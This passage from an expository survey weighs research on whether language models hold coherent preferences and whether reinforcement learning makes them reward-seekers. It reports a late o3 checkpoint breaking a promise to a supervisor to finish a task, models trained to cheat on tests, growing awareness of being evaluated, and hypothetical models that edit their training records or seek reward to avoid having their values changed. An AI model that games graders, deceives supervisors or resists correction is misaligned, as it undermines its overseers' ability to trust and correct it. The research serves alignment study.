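| Plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | not applicable |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could do better, since urging them to try hard improved their work in nearly every case. The judges could also tell better work from worse, and the better pieces differed in measurable ways, such as length and vocabulary.

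Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations for why offering a preferred outcome did not improve the models' essays. It did not help more when the model ranked that outcome far above the alternative, and it did not help when the models could reason before writing. It also did no better than a prompt that promised funding for a children's hospital. The plea had easily outperformed that same prompt, so the models had not already been doing their best. The prospect of saving a thousand lives had no more effect than offering no outcome.

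The models may have doubted that the imaginary sponsor was real, a possibility the researchers did not rule out. A person who would rather save a thousand lives than ten might also write the same essay for either prize if they thought the competition was made up. The results for harmful outcomes count somewhat against this explanation. The models tended to do worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome affected their work. An agent that cared about the outcome would behave this way, but so would one that training had taught to respond poorly to any request connected with harm, and the researchers had picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid.

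The second explanation fits Turner's account of values as influences that are active in some contexts. One learned influence may govern answers to "which would you prefer?" while others govern how carefully a model writes. The fitted utility would then describe the model's answers accurately but be unrelated to how carefully it writes. A good fit supports the choice reading for the kind of question the researchers asked. It does not show that the model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, which the outcome reading requires.

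Zhou and Ackerman go somewhat further and conclude that worrying preferences found in this way are not necessarily a safety concern. They are right that one cannot infer a hidden goal from a ranking, but the ranking may still matter a good deal when people ask a model to choose, as they do. A model that ranks some nationalities above others could do harm if someone used it to allocate aid, whether or not the ranking would make it write a better essay.

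A 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which examined when models' preferences predict their later behaviour, also supports this distinction. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising where to give money is closer to a direct choice between outcomes than performing a task well or badly.

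Preferences fitted to one set of a model's choices may not predict another set. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the models' choices in games. It examined only the last round, when players have no later moves to plan for, so poor planning could not explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from the observed choices, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves. The effects on their partners and on the environment varied with the game and the model.

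### Inconsistency over long tasks

All these tests use short questions, while models increasingly work on tasks with many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail consistently or at random when they reason for longer. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all its error is bias. If it picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time, and error is measured as the squared difference between its answer and the right one, then 70% of its expected error is variance. The researchers call the share due to variance "error-incoherence".

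This share rose with the length of the reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

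As models in one family grew larger, the share of their error due to variance (inconsistency) fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that the failures of very capable AI systems will often look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is compatible with the finding that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, because the two measures are different. Someone who always wants to win at chess can lose in a different way each time, so results can vary even when the preference stays the same. Error-incoherence also depends on the target that the researchers choose. A model that consistently aimed at something else could still give widely varying answers if it reached that goal by different routes.

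The result bears more on whether a model can achieve what it ranks highly than on whether it has a ranking. A model might prefer the same outcome every time someone asks, yet fail to bring it about reliably over a hundred steps. However, averaging several attempts at the same problem reduced the share of error due to variance, so a system that combines many attempts could be much more consistent than a single attempt.

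## Whether reinforcement learning makes reward the thing maximised

Developers train most leading language models partly by reinforcement learning. This training can select a policy because it earns reward, without giving it any representation of reward. Such a model may therefore not be maximising reward, even though reward is the obvious candidate if it maximises anything.

### How reward changes a policy

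In the simplest policy-gradient method, an agent in situation *s* takes action *a* and receives reward *R*. The training algorithm then replaces the policy's parameters θ with

θ + α*R*∇log π(*a*|*s*).

The learning rate α sets the size of the update. The gradient ∇log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action the agent just took. A positive reward therefore makes that action more likely in similar situations, and a negative reward makes it less likely. If the task has many steps, *R* is the total reward that follows the action.

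Suppose the candy agent chooses only between candy and the book, and its policy has a single parameter, θ. It takes candy with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient is 1 − *p* when it takes candy and −*p* when it takes the book. Let α be 1, and let the reward be 1 for candy and 0 for the book.

| Action | Reward | θ afterwards | Chance of candy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 50% |
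| candy | 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| book | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| candy | 1 | 0.88 | 71% |

The agent now stores the number 0.88, which is not an estimate of any reward. A *Q*-learner's estimate for candy would settle at 1, but θ keeps rising as long as training continues. If the rewards and updates stopped, the agent would still take candy 71% of the time, because the reward is an input to the update, not to the policy. Rewards for actions the agent never takes have no effect, so a reward of 100 for a third option would never enter an update if the agent never tried that option.

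*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) describes a simulated creature that learns to steer towards light. Its brain has four neurons and three adjustable numbers: the strength of the connections on each side of the body, the strength of those that cross over, and the creature's speed in the dark. Before each attempt, the learning algorithm changes the numbers slightly at random. It then shifts them in the direction of the change if the attempt went better than earlier ones, and away from it if the attempt went worse. This method is cruder than the policy gradient, but here too none of the three numbers stands for reward.

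### Turner's case against reward as the target

Turner argued in 2022 that agents trained by policy gradients generally do not optimise for reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. As in shard theory, the reward from the taste strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or the decision to take out a wallet. Those thoughts are about pizza, shops and friends. Reward does not create thoughts about reward by itself, but if the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and enough such updates would produce a reward optimiser.

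Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand that the button changes its policy. It could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to do so again. But its decisions come from circuits concerned with rubbish. If it spent its time pressing the button, it would clear away less rubbish, so by its own standards it has a reason to leave the button alone.

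Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that they require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than any real agent would. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to take it.

He also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimisers. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training that selects for reward selects just as much for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

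Turner concludes that designers should think of reward as a schedule for reinforcing computations rather than a measure of how good each outcome is. Potential-based bonuses support this view because they change the reward for individual steps without changing which policy is best.

The argument shows that reward-seeking is not automatic, but it could still be common. Turner himself expected intelligent agents to acquire some weaker desires for reward. He thought that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

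### Objections to the argument

Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly. Q-learning and MuZero choose actions using estimates of future reward, so these agents represent predicted reward as a utility. Predicted reward can differ from actual reward, so if candy brought reward during training but not afterwards, a Q-learner with fixed estimates would still take it. Turner accepts that an agent would seek reward if it were defined as choosing whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. He doubts that combining search with a learned evaluator is enough to make an agent seek reward, and suspects that much depends on how much of the agent's computation goes into search at run time.

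A more serious objection for language models is that a capable policy may understand how its trainers reward it. In 2022 Turner asked why an untrained agent would think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, then do it" any more than "if putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue, then do it". But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before it undergoes any. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this. He wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback might well strengthen thoughts about reward, and that the question was empirical.

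The comparison with the blue wall is also weaker when training covers many tasks, because clearing rubbish, solving mazes and writing sonnets all bring reward but need not involve a blue wall. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking across many tasks while reinforcing each specialised habit in only one.

Turner was not the first to distinguish what training rewards from what a policy pursues. Evan Hubinger and colleagues did so in 2019, in their work on networks that learn to search for ways of achieving a goal of their own. Turner went further by doubting that reward would be the main thing a policy pursued. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls two systems that did well in training for the wrong reason. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray,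 and a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin that earned it reward. The agent's behaviour supports Turner's view up to a point, since it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, Turner's robot is not reward-seeking, even if it receives a lot of reward.

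When a grader rewards helping users, a model that wants to please the grader behaves exactly like one that wants to help the users. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, giving them false beliefs that put the two aims in conflict. They chose fine-tuning because a claim in the prompt would have been less convincing, and a model might have recognised it as a test. The documents described what the grader and the users each preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no described behaviour to imitate.

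For each comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (compact Python code for building a list) and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others too.

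Let *R*(G: *f*, D: not *f*) be how often a copy's programs have feature *f* when it believes that the grader G prefers *f* and the other party D prefers the alternative. The measure of siding with the grader is

Δ = logit *R*(G: *f*, D: not *f*) − logit *R*(G: not *f*, D: *f*),

where logit *p* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 40%, Δ is 1.39 − (−0.41), or about 1.8. A positive number means that the model's style moved towards what it believed the grader preferred. Logits make it possible to compare features that start out common with features that start out rare.

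The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. It had still moved towards users compared with the original model, which already favoured the grader. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in which party a model favours than for determining which party it favours.

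They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three programming style features, six pairings of four parties and two directions of conflict. The fourth party was European Union law, which they included as a control because they expected it to matter little to a model writing code.

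On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The shift toward the grader was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other sets. The researchers considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, but found that neither adequately explained the trend.

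In the most striking task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its programming work. This time the documents set honesty against finishing the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed | Δ |
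|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Most of the change in how often it broke the promise came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. This would be expected if it had already assumed that only finished tasks earned reward, but the result does not prove that. In one transcript, it reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether tests passed, then made the promise and broke it.

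The researchers also tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5.

The rise did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports, however, that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version mentioned that it might be in a test. A model can evidently become more aware of being tested without becoming measurably more inclined to seek its grader's approval. Olmo's training may also have been too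 short or too narrow to produce the effect found in o3.

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader affect what some models do, but they don't show how the network stores or uses those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues mention work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 in which probes detected different internal activity in environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. The difference grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is evidence that the model represents the grader and that this representation affects its behaviour. A represented utility would also need a score that rises with the expected reward.

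### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help explain why reward-seeking increased in o3, if it did. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

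The policy-gradient update shows why this could happen. Let *q* be how often a model shows some trait, and let *J* be its expected reward. On average, a small update changes *q* by approximately

Δ*q* ≈ α∇*q* · ∇*J*.

The product is positive when the parameter changes that raise reward also make the trait more common. If training is divided equally among *N* environments with expected rewards *J*₁ to *J*ₙ, this becomes

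Δ*q* ≈ (α/*N*) Σ ∇*q* · ∇*J*ᵢ.

A habit that helps in only one environment contributes to only one of the *N* terms in the sum, so dividing by *N* reduces its growth as environments are added. This need not happen to a strategy that helps in every environment, because it contributes to all *N* terms.

Suppose that in each environment a model can use a trick that works only there, reason about what the grader wants, or do neither. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the last earns 0. Initially, the model uses the local trick 1% of the time and reasons about the grader 0.1% of the time. With a single environment, the trick becomes common first, because the model tries it ten times as often and training reinforces it ten times as much. With ten environments, each trick gets a tenth of the updates, while reasoning about the grader benefits from all of them, so training reinforces the two equally.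 With more than ten, reasoning about the grader becomes common first. Once it reliably earns the reward, training reinforces the tricks little, because using them adds little reward.

If reasoning about the grader starts at 0.01% instead, the threshold rises to 100 environments. *Physics of RL* describes a similar trade-off in an earlier toy model, where reward-seeking that is rarer at the start needs more varied training to become dominant. The boundary between the runs where it does and doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also stresses the policy's starting point, and calls training's tendency to amplify what is already common "rich-get-richer dynamics".

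All this assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out. In the example with starting rates of 1% and 0.1%, if only a tenth of each update to reasoning about the grader carries over, the threshold rises from 10 environments to 91. If nothing carries over, adding environments makes no difference. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) assumes that the carry-over depends on how similar the environments are. If so, a model might learn to reason about graders in every kind of programming task but hardly do so in conversation.

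Varied training also favours other general strategies, such as doing what the user asked, which works in most environments provided that graders reward it. Reasoning about the grader has an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, such as a program that passes its tests without working properly. The prediction about varied training therefore also depends on graders being flawed.

### Seeking reward everywhere or only in some contexts

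A policy that seeks reward has a more definite target than Turner's candy-lover, whose rules had no common measure. It can compare actions by the reward it expects from each. But it may do this only in some contexts, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain range of inputs. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

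Such a model would have a shard for reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, uses the term "cognitive pattern" for something much like a shard. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the AI does. On this account, one can ask how much influence reward-seeking has in each context instead of asking whether the model is a reward-seeker.

Repeating the contrastive experiment in situations less and less like training, such as casual conversation or long research projects, could distinguish a model that seeks reward only in certain contexts from one that seeks it generally. Δ should shrink towards zero for the first, but stay large for the second wherever the model believes that something is grading it. The results for o3 come from programming tasks and a test about falsifying reports, and the trend varied even among the programming tasks.

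Researchers could also suppress the network's internal representation of the grader, as found in programming tasks, and test whether the model's behaviour in conversation changes. If it does, the same mechanism probably operates in both settings. If it doesn't, the model might have separate habits in the two settings, or no such habit in conversation.

Neither test would show that the model maximises reward. Højmark and colleagues offered their models two styles or two courses of action, and a model that always takes the one its grader prefers might still seek only enough reward to pass. A further experiment could vary the size of the reward and the effort needed to earn it, and let the model give up some reward in a programming task for more in a conversation. A general maximiser would trade at a consistent rate, whereas a contextual reward-seeker could rank its options within each task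 but have no rate of exchange between tasks, like the candy agent with its two states of hunger.

A model might also seek reward everywhere, but only as a means to something else, such as keeping trainers from changing its values. The contrastive measure does not distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake. If a grader still scores the model but the model believes the score can no longer affect anything else it cares about, a model that wants reward for its own sake should keep trying to score well, while one that wants it only as a means should stop.

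Even if reinforcement learning made a model seek reward, it would be unclear exactly what the model wanted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. A model might want the grader's approval, a high number in the training record, or whatever makes developers keep it in use. Actions that achieve one of these during training usually achieve the others, but a model that could edit the record unnoticed could get a high number without the grader's approval. Once the model is in use, there is often no grader or number, so a model that wants as much reward as possible must first decide what counts as reward.
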